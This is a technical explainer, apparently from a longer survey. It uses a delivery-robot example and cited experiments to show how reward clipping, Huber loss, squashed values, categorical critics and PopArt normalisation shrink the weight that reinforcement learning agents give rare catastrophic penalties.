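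A short workshop paper compared OFFER with a plain policy gradient on a simulated robot arm and on three versions of mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Averaged over 48 runs, penalties were substantially lower with OFFER in all four tests. The paper presents its results only as graphs and uses only one comparison method, so the results support the idea but do not measure the benefit precisely.

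OFFER also has to encounter a disaster before it can learn to make that disaster more common. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) calls this a cold start problem, in which natural sampling provides almost no signal about an extremely rare event. It addresses this by starting with a distribution that already overlaps with the rare event.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient noise is lowest when a program samples each situation in proportion to its natural probability times the size of its gradient. For the robot's three kinds of trip, these products are 1, 1.5 and 2.5, so half of all simulated trips should end in a collision. The standard deviation of the gradient then falls from 112 to about 4.6, and the standard error equals the average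 gradient after about five trips instead of 3,100.

Because the gradient sizes are unknown in practice, He and colleagues train a small network to predict which situations will end in failure and sample those more often. They correct approximately for the oversampling when they draw training batches. After 12 rounds of training on two simulated manipulation tasks, this reduced the average failure rate from 5.84% to 2.34%, while training on randomly collected situations reduced it to 3.36%. Total data and computing time may have differed between the two methods.

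On another set of tasks, the policy trained by oversampling risky situations failed slightly more often than the original (2.13% against 1.87%). The failure rate fell to 1.40% only when the program used the new policy for risky situations and the original for the rest. These experiments measured failure rates and didn't involve penalties in the thousands, but they suggest that oversampling can help modern robot policies.

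Importance sampling becomes difficult on long trips because the per-step weights multiply. Suppose a simulator raises the chance of a collision to 5% per step. Over 12 steps, 54% of trips finish safely, with a weight of about 1.8 each. Over 200 steps, only about one trip in 29,000 finishes safely, with a weight of about 28,000, so ordinary safe trips become rare events with extreme weights.

Zhao and Chen (2025), in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling*, ran into this problem when estimating how often queues overflow. They replaced the product of weights along a path with a single learned weight for each state, which gave lower errors than the usual method. The weights can also become very large if the simulator makes some kinds of failure more common but neglects others. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language model failures, calls this under-coverage.

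### When bootstrapping needs less data

The estimate of 100,000 trips assumes that the agent averages complete returns. Bootstrapping can require far less data if a disaster develops through several intermediate states. Cheng and Weare prove this for least-squares temporal-difference learning (LSTD) in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024). LSTD counts how often each state leads to each other state, then calculates all the values at once by solving the equations that link them, with no learning rate.

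For example, suppose a collision required three events in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10: the robot runs late, it takes a corner too fast, and someone steps into its path. The probability of a collision is still 1 in 1,000, so estimating it with a relative error of 10% would take 99,900 complete trips. If the simulator can start the robot at any of the three stages, 2,700 short samples of each stage are enough, and the agent can learn the probability mostly from near misses.

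Cheng and Weare tested LSTD on chains of 20, 40 and 80 states, in which reaching the end takes exponentially longer as the chain grows. The relative error of averaging complete returns also grew exponentially. The relative error of LSTD grew more slowly than n³, where n is the number of states. Their theorem guarantees that the data needed for a given relative accuracy grows no faster than n³ under three conditions:

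- Every state must be the starting point of a reasonable share of the samples, at least α/n for some constant α.
- Steps whose probability stays above a fixed minimum must connect all the states, however long the chain is.
- Long jumps between distant states must be very unlikely.

The first condition matters a great deal. If the robot in the example always starts at the depot, only one trip in 100 reaches the third stage, and LSTD again needs 99,900 trips. Cheng and Weare saw a similar effect when they drew starting states from the chain's long-run distribution. LSTD's error then grew exponentially, and with 80 states the method usually produced no estimate.

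As originally defined, the delivery robot's collision happens in a single step with probability 0.001. LSTD would therefore give the same estimate of the short route's value as the plain average, which is 12 minus 10,000 times the observed share of collisions.

Deep critics don't meet the theorem's conditions either. They use neural networks instead of a finite table, and Cheng and Weare leave that case to future work. Deep critics also learn through many small updates, and Cheng and Weare note that temporal-difference learning of this kind converges very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur. A deep critic's data come mostly from the agent's own behaviour, so a cautious agent rarely visits the states just before a disaster. Bootstrapping with a neural network can also become unstable, as the previous section described. The theorem shows that near misses can replace most of the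 data on actual disasters, but it doesn't show that a deep critic would learn from them this efficiently.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, combined temporal-difference learning with importance sampling. In a small grid with moving lava, they estimated a failure probability of about 0.004 from roughly 550 episodes, while plain averaging needed 19,300. They stored the values in a table for that test, but for larger tasks they chose a Gaussian process, a statistical model that works well with little data, partly because deep networks perform poorly on imbalanced data and tend to forget earlier training.

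## What do clipping and squashing do to the severity of a catastrophe?

A penalty of 10,000 is hard to learn from because it is thousands of times larger than the other numbers in training. Most deep reinforcement learning programs shrink large numbers somewhere between the reward and the critic. They may limit each reward, limit how much each error changes the critic, compress the value scale, or restrict the range of values the critic can output. Any of these can make the delivery robot's short route, worth 2, look better than the safe route, worth 10. The severity is usually lost when the program shrinks the numbers before averaging over lucky and unlucky trips.

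### Reward clipping

Clipping became common with DQN. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) used one network design and one set of training settings for seven Atari games. The highest possible returns in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Because scores vary so much between games, the DQN researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. This limited the size of the errors and made it easier to use the same learning rate for all the games. The researchers warned that it could also hurt performance, because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

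Under this rule, a delivery still earns the robot 1, but a collision costs 1 instead of 10,000. The short route is then worth

12 − 0.001 × 1 = 11.999

and the robot takes it. Raising C to a million changes nothing. Even if every short trip ended in a collision, the route would be worth 11, which is still more than 10.

Clipping also removes nearly all the noise that the penalty causes. The standard deviation of the short route's return falls from 316 to 0.03, so the robot quickly and reliably learns to prefer this dangerous route.

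Many programs clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1 instead of keeping only their sign. If the designer first divides all rewards by 10,000, clipping to this range preserves the ratio between the collision penalty and the delivery reward, whereas keeping only the sign would turn each delivery's 0.0001 back into 1.

A wider clipping range helps only if it is very wide. If the program clips rewards at −500, the effective severity is 500. The robot needs a limit below −2,000, but a reward of that size is still an extreme outlier.

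A clipped penalty can also add up if the agent receives it at every step after a collision, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 the discounted total is only 100. Reaching the break-even penalty of 2,000 would require a γ of about 0.9995.

Researchers still clip rewards. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains its Atari agents on rewards of −1, 0 and 1 but reports the unclipped game scores. Scoring agents on the original rewards can reveal that clipping has changed their behaviour, but a rare catastrophe may not occur during a short evaluation.

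### How clipping changes play

Saunders and colleagues encountered this limit in Space Invaders, where they defined a catastrophe as the agent shooting its own defensive barriers. Because they clipped the agent's rewards, no penalty could outweigh the points from a whole game, and the comparison agent never completely stopped shooting the barriers.

Clipping may not be the main reason, because the comparison agents in Pong and Road Runner had the same problem with unclipped rewards. Blocking worked better. In Space Invaders, a human, and later a program trained to imitate the human, stopped each dangerous shot before it happened. The agent caused no catastrophes and still played well. Clipping can't weaken blocking, because blocking doesn't rely on the agent learning how bad a catastrophe is.

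Van Hasselt and colleagues compared clipped and unclipped agents, using PopArt to keep the unclipped ones stable. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth at most 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600. The clipped agent did not favor ghosts over pellets, while the unclipped agent learned to chase ghosts and scored higher.

In Time Pilot, the agent trained with clipped rewards scored more points in the long run. The unclipped agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer. The researchers partly blame the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away, so an agent can still act shortsightedly even when its rewards are right.

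Both examples involve large positive rewards. Skiing, a downhill race in which each missed gate adds five seconds to the skier's time, is a closer match to a catastrophe penalty. Researchers describe its rewards differently. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) say in *Agent57* that the agent receives its whole reward at the end, in proportion to the time taken. Schaul and colleagues describe large negative rewards at every step. Wang and Ueda describe a small negative reward at each step, with the penalties for missed gates arriving at the end.

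Clipping ruins the game's objective under any of these descriptions. If the whole reward comes at the end, every run scores −1, however slow the skier was. If only the gate penalties come at the end, missing every gate is penalized no more than taking one extra step, so the best policy under clipping is to ignore the gates and reach the bottom as fast as possible.

Agents can learn Skiing from unclipped rewards. Wang and Ueda's C-DQN achieved the best test performance reported at the time, using a compressed value scale and a discount factor close to 1. Schaul and colleagues found that much of the difficulty came from starting the critic's predictions near zero, although typical returns are far below zero. In one setup, the average prediction took 500 million frames to become accurate. Starting the predictions at a realistic negative level helped the agent pass human performance in under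 2 billion frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57. Agents can therefore learn from large negative rewards when those rewards are frequent and predictable, but these results are weaker evidence about a penalty that arrives once in 1,000 trips.

Multiplying all the rewards in a game by one number preserves their relative sizes, which clipping can erase. *First return, then explore* (2020) scaled rewards this way because, in games such as Skiing and Pitfall, the size of a reward reflects how much each rewarded or punished action matters. It based the multiplier on the rewards in successful demonstrations, to keep values similar in size across games. But demonstrations of the robot driving safely would contain no collisions, so the multiplier would stay near 1 and the penalty would remain a huge outlier.

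### The case for clipping

The best argument for clipping is its performance in most Atari games. Schaul and colleagues compared it with PopArt, a compressed value scale and their own scaling method on 57 games, and clipping produced a significantly higher mean score than the others. They trained only one agent per game, so the result for any single game is uncertain. Their explanation is that many Atari games reward players who collect points often, whatever the size of each reward. Even in Ms. Pac-Man, they found that an agent pursuing clipped rewards could achieve the higher total score, which weakens the ghosts as an argument against clipping.

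Clipping also makes training easier to tune. Van Hasselt and colleagues recorded the typical size of the gradients in each game. With clipping, the sizes varied between games by a factor of almost 10,000. Without it, they varied by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate could have suited every game.

These benefits depend on whether the frequency of rewards is a good guide to the total score. A collision breaks that link because its penalty is deliberately set to outweigh the rewards from thousands of deliveries. Schaul and colleagues themselves say that clipping can make a game impossible to solve, and give Skiing and Bowling as examples.

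As a compromise, their agent has ten value functions, five that learn from clipped rewards and five that learn from unclipped ones. At the start of each game, it picks the function that seems most likely to earn a high unclipped score. This lets it use clipping where clipping helps, but the agent could still choose badly when catastrophes are rare. With a clipped function, the robot would take the short route, which earns 12 on 999 trips out of 1,000 and would look like the best choice until a collision happened.

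### Error clipping

A designer who stops clipping rewards may still lose the penalty at the next stage. DQN limited temporal-difference errors to between −1 and 1 as well as rewards, and van Hasselt and colleagues had to remove both limits in their unclipped agents. Programs often limit errors through the Huber loss, which for an error e = y − V is

L(e) = ½e² if |e| ≤ 1

L(e) = |e| − ½ otherwise

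The Huber loss with a threshold of 1 is quadratic for errors between −1 and 1 and linear for errors of larger magnitude, so an error of −10,000 produces the same gradient with respect to the critic's estimate as an error of −1.

Suppose the robot's rewards are unclipped and the critic learns a single value V for the short route from complete trips. An ordinary trip pulls V up by 12 − V, and a collision pulls it down by 1. The value settles where the two pulls balance:

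(1 − p)·(12 − V) = p·1

V = 12 − p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.001, V is again 11.999. The penalty C no longer appears in the equation, so its size has no effect.

This formula holds as long as no more than half the trips end in a collision. Above that point, V drops to just above 12 − C, or about −9,988. The Huber loss therefore makes the critic learn a value close to the median return, so whichever outcome is less likely, a collision or an ordinary trip, has little effect on the estimate.

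A larger threshold preserves more of the penalty:

| Huber threshold | Learned value of the short route | Effective severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.999 | 1 |
| 100 | 11.90 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 11.00 | 1,001 |
| 2,500 | 9.50 | 2,503 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 10,000 |

The robot chooses correctly only if the threshold is above about 1,998, almost the same as the break-even penalty. A threshold that high would do little to stabilise training. Larger batches help when a program clips the gradient's norm, but not with the Huber loss, because it limits each example's gradient before the program averages the batch.

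Error clipping does less harm when the outcome is certain. If an action always causes a collision, every target is the same and the critic eventually learns the full penalty, though this may take a long time. With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of length 1, each update lowers the prediction by at most 0.001, so reaching −10,000 takes about ten million updates.

The severity can also disappear partway back from the collision to the junction. Suppose the robot skids on one short trip in 1,000, and every skid ends in a collision. The critic can learn that a skid is worth about −10,000 because a collision always follows. But from the state before, skids are rare and each one produces a very large error, so the Huber loss removes nearly all of their severity from that state's value.

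### Does the critic need the exact penalty?

Patterson, Liao and White (2022) argue in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* that a critic often doesn't need an exact estimate of how bad a disaster is. In cliff walking, the agent only has to learn that stepping off the cliff is worse than stepping towards the goal. With a squared loss, the critic uses much of its limited capacity to estimate the exact value of falling, which can make its other predictions worse.

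This argument works when the agent directly chooses between a safe action and a disastrous one. On the short route, however, the collision is a matter of chance. The robot has to weigh two extra deliveries against a small probability of a large loss, and it can't do that without a rough estimate of the loss.

Patterson and colleagues propose a different way of using the Huber function that avoids the problem in principle. DQN applies it to each error separately and then averages the results. They average the errors for each state first and apply the function to that average. At a value V, the average error for the short route is

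0.999 × (12 − V) + 0.001 × (−9,988 − V) = 2 − V

This is zero only when V = 2, so the correct value gives the lowest loss whatever the threshold. The paper confirms that the solution to this loss is the true expected return when a critic stores values in a table. It says that where DQN's own updates settle is an open question, although the robot's case is simple enough to solve by hand.

In practice, a second predictor has to estimate the average error for each state from individual errors, and the program then limits that estimate to the threshold. The second predictor still has to learn from an occasional error of −10,000, so estimating a rare event is still difficult. The version for learning a policy, QRC-Huber, also uses the raw error in part of each update. When a collision ends the trip, that part is the entire update, so the critic still takes the full step. QRC-Huber therefore preserves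 the severity but doesn't protect the network from the spike.

Patterson and colleagues tested QRC-Huber on five small control tasks, with 100 runs per method. Its average performance was far better than DQN's on four of them. On a cliff task designed to be hard for squared errors, the same algorithm with a squared loss did poorly. QRC-Huber also beat DQN on five miniature Atari games, but no reward in those games exceeds 1.

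In a separate test with a rare disaster, the first state had a 1% chance of ending the episode at once with a reward of −1,000, and otherwise led into a chain of 49 ordinary states. The critic described all the states with only five features. Across all states together, the values that minimised the new loss were slightly more accurate than those that minimised the squared loss, but this doesn't show whether the value of the dangerous first state was accurate.

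### Squashed values

Another approach leaves rewards and errors unchanged and trains the critic on a compressed scale. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used version to replace reward clipping. They point out that in a one-throw version of Bowling, clipping gives the same reward for knocking down one pin as for all ten. Their agent, which also learned from human demonstrations, used unclipped rewards and beat the average human in 40 of 42 Atari games.

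The agent compresses each value z with the function

h(z) = sign(z)·(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

where ε is 0.01. A collision target of −9,999 becomes about −199. To form a target, the program converts the critic's next prediction back to ordinary units, adds the reward, and compresses the result:

y = h(r + γ·h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

A stronger alternative is the symmetric logarithm:

f(z) = sign(z)·ln(|z| + 1)

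On this scale, an ordinary short trip has a return of ln 13, or 2.565, and a trip with a collision has −ln 9,989, or −9.209. A critic trained with the squared error learns their average:

0.999 × 2.565 − 0.001 × 9.209 = 2.553

Converting this back gives e^2.553 − 1, or about 11.85, although the route is worth 2. The penalty that would make the short route look worse than the safe one also rises sharply:

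| Value scale | Learned value of the short route | Effective severity | Penalty needed to avoid the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary units | 2 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Square root, ε = 0.01 | 10.68 | 1,320 | 17,500 |
| Square root, ε = 0.001 | 11.21 | 790 | 55,000 |
| Square root, ε = 0 | 11.28 | 720 | 83,000 |
| Symmetric logarithm | 11.85 | 150 | about 10⁷¹ |

A designer could compensate for the square root by making the penalty larger, but this would hardly work for the logarithm. It works better for the square root partly because of the term εz, which grows in direct proportion to the penalty. With ε = 0.01, this term supplies about half of the −199. Pohlen and colleagues added it for a different reason, to stop small changes in the critic's output from causing disproportionately large changes in the converted value.

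These figures assume that the critic learns from complete trips. With one-step targets, the averaging happens in the state before the last delivery, whose true value is −9. The symmetric logarithm values that state at 0.98, and the square root with ε = 0.01 values it at 0.49. Adding the eleven earlier deliveries gives the short route a value of 11.98 or 11.49 at the junction, so bootstrapping loses even more of the severity in this example.

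### Why chance matters

Squashing does no harm to the final values if every outcome is certain. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the critic then learns exactly the squashed version of the correct values, as long as h always increases. Each action has only one correct target, so reversing the squashing recovers the original value, and the best action stays the same. Skiing is close to this case, since a missed gate brings a known penalty.

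When outcomes are random, the critic averages compressed values and then converts the result back. This gives the correct average only if the compression is multiplication by a constant. Otherwise, a rare extreme outcome loses most of its weight. For random tasks, Pohlen and colleagues prove only that training converges under certain assumptions, and the values it converges to may differ from the true ones.

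*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) addresses this problem. It uses a logarithmic scale to make small differences between actions easier to learn when rewards are far away. It notes that the average of several numbers' logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the numbers' average. A critic that learns the average logarithm of a loss can therefore underestimate the average loss.

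Their remedy has two parts. The first is to learn gains and losses separately, with one output of the network for each, and subtract the losses at the end. The second is to average over chance in ordinary units before using the logarithm. If the current estimate in ordinary units is x and the new target is U, the program first calculates

Û = x + β·(U − x)

where β is a small learning rate. It then moves the compressed estimate a little way towards f(Û), using a second learning rate. Because Û is only slightly different from x, the logarithm is nearly a straight line between them and distorts the average much less.

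Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the values converge to the correct ones, but only if β shrinks towards zero. In their Atari experiments, they fixed it at 0.1. For the robot, that would be far too large. If the program uses ln(x + 1) for losses, trains on complete trips and has a very small second learning rate, the estimates settle at these values:

| β | Estimated loss from collisions | Estimated value of the short route |
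|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 11.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 11.31 |
| 0.001 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.0001 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Correct value | 10 | 2 |

One collision raises Û by about 1,000 when β = 0.1, which is well beyond the range where the logarithm is nearly linear, but by only 1 when β = 0.0001. A small β slows learning, though, because the two learning rates multiply. The method can preserve a catastrophe's severity, but the designer has to choose β to suit the size of the penalty.

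Chance events in the task can make targets random, and so can the agent's own exploratory moves if the critic evaluates the policy that makes them, as Sarsa does. A network may also average the targets of two states it can't distinguish, and the method can't fully separate this averaging from averaging over chance.

### Critics with a fixed range of values

A categorical critic predicts a probability for each of several fixed values, called bins, rather than a single number. Its value estimate is the average of the bins, weighted by these probabilities. When a target falls between two bins, the program can split the probability between them so that their weighted average equals the target.

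A target beyond the last bin has no such place, and the program typically assigns it to the nearest one. If the robot's bins run from −20 to 20, a trip worth −9,988 counts as −20. The short route's value becomes

0.999 × 12 − 0.001 × 20 = 11.968

for an effective severity of 32. The robot needs a lowest bin below about −1,988 to prefer the safe route.

Extending the range avoids the truncation but can make the bins very coarse. If 41 evenly spaced bins run from −10,000 to 20, they are about 250 apart. The critic can still represent the average exactly, but the gap of 8 between the two routes then corresponds to moving only about 3 percentage points of probability between neighbouring bins. Scaling down all the rewards to fit a narrow range, as FlashSAC does, causes the same problem.

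Uneven spacing works better. The bins can be close together near zero and far apart at the extremes, for instance at 0, ±1.72, ±6.39, ±19.09 and so on up to ±22,025, with each bin's distance from zero close to e times the previous one for large values. An ordinary return of 12 lies between 6.39 and 19.09, and a collision return of −9,988 lies between −8,102 and −22,025. After enough trips, the critic's probabilities for the short route are:

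| Bin | Probability | Contribution to the value |
|---|---|---|
| −22,025 | 0.000135 | −2.98 |
| −8,102 | 0.000865 | −7.00 |
| 6.39 | 0.5575 | 3.56 |
| 19.09 | 0.4415 | 8.43 |
| Total | 1 | 2.00 |

The value is exactly right, even though the bins near the collision are thousands apart, because the program splits each target between bins and averages the bins in ordinary units. If it did both on the logarithmic scale and converted the result afterwards, it would get 11.85 again.

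Categorical critics also limit the size of each update. They usually train with the cross-entropy loss, where the gradient for each bin's score is the difference between its predicted and target probabilities, so its magnitude is never larger than 1. Penalties of 10 and 10,000 produce gradients of similar size at the critic's output, but they raise the probabilities of different bins. Each bin has a fixed value that represents the severity, so the network doesn't need an enormous update to learn a large penalty.

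However, when a bin is worth −22,025, a small error in its probability can greatly change the value estimate. If the critic mistakenly gave that bin a probability of 0.001 on the safe route, the route's estimated value would fall from 10 to about −12. Spill-over between similar states could cause such an error, as could a poorly trained network that leaves a little probability on every bin. Bins with extreme values can therefore preserve a real risk but also make an agent too cautious.

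As with other critics, a categorical critic's estimates can stop reflecting the penalty once the replay buffer no longer contains any collisions. The estimated value of the short route then rises back towards 12.

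## What does PopArt keep of a catastrophe's severity, and what does it discard?

Clipping and squashing lose severity because they shrink the penalty for a collision more than the reward for a delivery. Normalisation preserves their ratio by dividing both by the same number. But the program has to measure that number during training, and a single collision can change it a hundredfold. PopArt, the best-known normalisation method, rescales the critic's targets, while others rescale rewards, errors or advantages.

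### How PopArt works

PopArt stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The program keeps a running mean μ of the critic's targets and a running mean ν of their squares, and each new target y updates both:

μ ← (1 − β)·μ + β·y

ν ← (1 − β)·ν + β·y²

σ = √(ν − μ²)

The scale σ is the running standard deviation of the targets. The rate β sets how many recent targets it covers, roughly 1/β.

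The network's last layer outputs a normalised prediction, n(s) = w·h(s) + b, where h(s) is the output of the layers below. Training pulls n(s) towards the normalised target (y − μ)/σ, and the program converts the prediction back to ordinary units with

V(s) = σ·n(s) + μ

A change in μ or σ would by itself alter every prediction. Before each gradient step, the program therefore adjusts the last layer to compensate:

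w ← (σ_old/σ_new)·w

b ← (σ_old·b + μ_old − μ_new)/σ_new

Van Hasselt and colleagues prove three propositions about this procedure. Proposition 1 states that the adjustment leaves V(s) unchanged for every state. When the new w and b are substituted into the conversion formula, σ_new and μ_new cancel, leaving the old prediction.

Proposition 2 limits the size of a normalised target:

|y − μ|/σ ≤ √((1 − β)/β)

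The limit exists because PopArt includes an extreme target in its statistics before the critic learns from it. If the target is a distance d from the old mean, it adds β(1 − β)d² to the variance and is (1 − β)d from the new mean. Dividing that distance by the square root of the added variance gives the limit. With β = 10⁻⁴, no normalised target can exceed 100 in magnitude, whatever the reward.

Under plain SGD, a critic with PopArt learns exactly like one without it when both are compared in unnormalized units, except that the updates to every layer below the last are divided by σ² (Proposition 3).

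### The first collision

Suppose the delivery robot takes each route half the time and its critic learns from complete trips. Before the first collision, the returns at the junction are 10 and 12, so μ is 11 and σ is 1. Then a collision produces a target of −9,988. With β = 10⁻⁴, the statistics change as follows, and the last two rows assume no further collisions:

| | Before | After, C = 10,000 | After, C = 1,000,000 |
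|---|---|---|---|
| Mean μ | 11 | 10 | −89 |
| Scale σ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Normalised collision target | – | −100 | −100 |
| Normalised difference between returns of 10 and 12 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Trips until σ has halved | – | 13,900 | 13,900 |
| Trips until σ is back to 2 | – | 81,000 | 173,000 |

The two penalties differ by a factor of 100 but produce the same normalised target. The difference in severity is held in σ, and everything else the critic has to learn becomes 100 times smaller on the normalised scale.

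Without the adjustment to the last layer, this one collision would ruin the other predictions. The network's outputs of +1 for the short route and −1 for the safe route would stand for values of about 110 and −90. The adjustment changes the outputs to 0.02 and 0, which still stand for 12 and 10.

In practice the scale would not recover, because this robot collides about once every 2,000 trips and the statistics cover about 10,000 trips. With C = 10,000, σ settles at about 224. The true gap of 8 between the routes is then 0.036 in normalised units, and a typical collision target is about −45.

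### What the critic keeps

PopArt does not change what the critic learns to predict. While σ is steady, the squared error in normalised units is the ordinary squared error divided by a constant, so the expected return minimises both. For the short route, the expected return is 2. The critic's output also stays in ordinary units, so a designer can compare the learned value with the intended penalty.

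Proposition 3 implies that, with plain SGD, PopArt changes nothing for a critic that is only a table or a single linear layer, because such a critic has no lower layers. The value estimate for the state before the last delivery still settles at −9, and the effective severity is the full 10,000, even while σ keeps changing abruptly.

The same equivalence means that PopArt does not reduce the first collision's effect on the last layer. The collision still lowers the predicted value of that state, and of similar states, as much as it would without PopArt.

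PopArt discards severity in the lower layers. These layers have to learn which features of a scene predict a collision, such as a wet road, and their update is proportional to the error divided by σ². For the first collision with C = 10,000, this is 10,000/100², or 1, so the collision changes the lower layers only as much as an ordinary error of 1 did before. With C = 1,000,000, it is 1,000,000/10,000², or 0.01, so a penalty 100 times larger has a hundredth of the effect on these layers.

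Ordinary errors lose more of their effect. With C = 10,000, an error of 1 immediately after the first collision changes the lower layers one ten-thousandth as much as before. These updates stay small because the robot's correct values all lie between −9 and 12, which keeps the last layer's weights small relative to σ. The updates would grow again if those weights became large, as they must to predict values near −10,000.

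Adam would gradually restore the size of the lower layers' updates. But it also gives the last layer's weights steps of a roughly fixed size on the normalised scale, and each step is σ times as large in ordinary units. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and σ at 224, one weight's step is about 0.022 in ordinary units. If 500 weights with features of size 1 move in the same direction, the predicted value shifts by about 11, which is more than the gap between the routes.

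### What happens to the policy

In an actor-critic method, PopArt can also rescale the policy's updates by dividing the advantage G − V(s) by σ. Dividing every advantage by the same positive number doesn't change its sign or the ratio between a collision's advantage and a delivery's. The ranking of policies within one task therefore stays the same if σ is roughly constant.

Whether σ stays nearly constant depends on β and on how often collisions happen. At one collision in 2,000 trips and β = 10⁻⁴, the statistics always include several collisions, so every trip is divided by nearly the same σ. If a collision instead happened once in a million trips and C were 10 million, the short route's value would still be 2, but σ would return to about 1 long before the next collision. Most ordinary trips would then count in full, while each collision would raise the σ it is divided by and count as −100.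 The effective severity in the policy's updates would be little more than 100, so training would favour the short route.

A smaller advantage also means a smaller step for the policy, and less weight against any other term in the training objective. Many programs add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random so that it continues to explore. If the bonus has weight κ, the policy that maximises the combined objective chooses the better of two routes with odds of

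e^(gap/(σ·κ)) to 1

With κ = 0.01 and σ fixed at its level for equal use of both routes, the probabilities of the worse choice are:

| Penalty | Scale σ | Taking the short route | Taking the worse of two collision-free routes worth 10 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 224 | 2.7% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 22,400 | 1.1% | 49.8% |

Without the division by σ, both probabilities would be practically zero. Multiplying the penalty by 100 barely helps with the dangerous choice, because the gap and σ grow together. It also makes the harmless choice almost random. The problem eases as the robot takes the short route less often, because collisions become rare and σ falls. A designer can also lower κ, but the right value depends on σ, which changes during training.

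### The 2016 experiments

Van Hasselt and colleagues also used their regression task with a rare huge target to test what adjusting the last layer contributes. They compared plain SGD, normalisation without the adjustment, and full PopArt, each with its best settings over 5,000 examples and 50 repetitions. Normalisation alone allowed the higher learning rate. But without the adjustment, errors on ordinary numbers rose after each huge target, because the change of scale altered those predictions. PopArt had much lower errors.

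PopArt worked best in this task with β at about 0.32. At that value, Proposition 2 limits a normalised target to about 1.5, and the scale returns to its ordinary level within about 25 examples. Forgetting the scale this quickly did no harm because the huge target and its input, a string of sixteen ones, only ever appeared together, so the network never had to average different outcomes for the same input. The robot, however, can either collide or complete an ordinary delivery from the same state. If its policy updates used advantages divided by a scale that changes this quickly, a collision would affect the policy no more than an ordinary delivery.

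The second experiment replaced reward and error clipping with PopArt in a Double Q-learning agent on 57 Atari games. With PopArt, the typical gradient had a length between about 1 and 20 in 95% of games, a much narrower range than with clipping. A single learning rate could therefore suit nearly every game.

The final scores were about as good overall as with clipping, but very different from game to game. PopArt matched or beat the clipped agent in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was +0.4% of the gap between random and human play, and the mean difference was +34%. Some individual results were:

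| Game | Clipped | PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 |
| Skiing | −9,022 | −13,585 |

Skiing is the game most relevant to catastrophes because it has large time penalties. Random play scores −17,098 and a human scores −4,337. The agent trained on clipped rewards closed 63% of the gap between them, while the PopArt agent closed only 28%. The agents' discount factor, which gives little weight to distant rewards, may partly explain why access to the true penalties did not help. None of the results isolates the effect of a rare penalty that depends on chance.

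PopArt can also fail when every reward is very small. In Luo's test with Catch, the agent still failed with PopArt when rewards were multiplied by 0.001.

### One agent with many tasks

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained a single policy on all 57 Atari games. Without PopArt, games with large scores dominate such training because their errors and advantages are larger. The researchers gave each game its own value output, mean μᵢ and scale σᵢ, and divided the policy's advantages by σᵢ so that all the games would have a similar influence on learning.

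The median score rose from 0.3% to 107% of human level with unclipped rewards, and from 60% to 111% with clipped rewards. An agent with a separate value output for each game but no normalisation did slightly worse than the original, so the gain came from the normalisation. On 30 three-dimensional tasks such as navigation and laser tag, the average score rose from 58% to 73%.

This equal treatment suits a benchmark in which every game counts the same. It can be dangerous when one task has higher stakes. Suppose the delivery robot also works in a warehouse, where the short route is worth 12, the safe route 10, and nobody can get hurt. One policy serves both places and can't tell them apart. Taking the short route everywhere gains 2 in the warehouse and loses 8 on the street, so the safe route is better overall. PopArt divides each figure by that task's own scale:

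| Task | Effect of choosing the short route | Scale σ | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | +2 | 1 | +2 |
| Street, C = 10,000 | −8 | 224 | −0.036 |
| Street, C = 1,000,000 | −998 | 22,400 | −0.045 |

Training now favours the short route in both places. A larger penalty can't correct this, because the street's normalised loss never exceeds about 0.045 as long as the two routes are equally common. The example is extreme, since a real policy's observations usually show where it is, so it can learn a different choice for each task. But the tasks still compete for the capacity of a shared network, and the street no longer gets more weight in that competition.

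Hessel and colleagues also changed the order of the steps, applying the gradient first and updating the statistics afterwards, so Proposition 2 does not cover the first extreme target. For the robot, the first collision would produce a normalised error of about −10,000 instead of −100. They note that a program could reverse the order but that their tasks did not require it. Their limits on the gradient's norm, between 10 and 100, would contain such a spike, but clipping the norm also discards severity.

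Equalising reward scales across tasks remains standard. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes such normalisation as generally good practice because it avoids overemphasising tasks with naturally larger rewards. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) rescales each task's rewards by the highest return seen in that task.

*Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for separate objectives within one task. Suppose two such objectives were deliveries and collisions, with largest magnitudes of 12 and 10,000, and the program divided each objective by its largest magnitude. With equal weights, one collision would then be as bad as losing 12 deliveries. The designer could restore the intended severity by adjusting the weights, but would need to know both divisors.

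### Normalising the rewards

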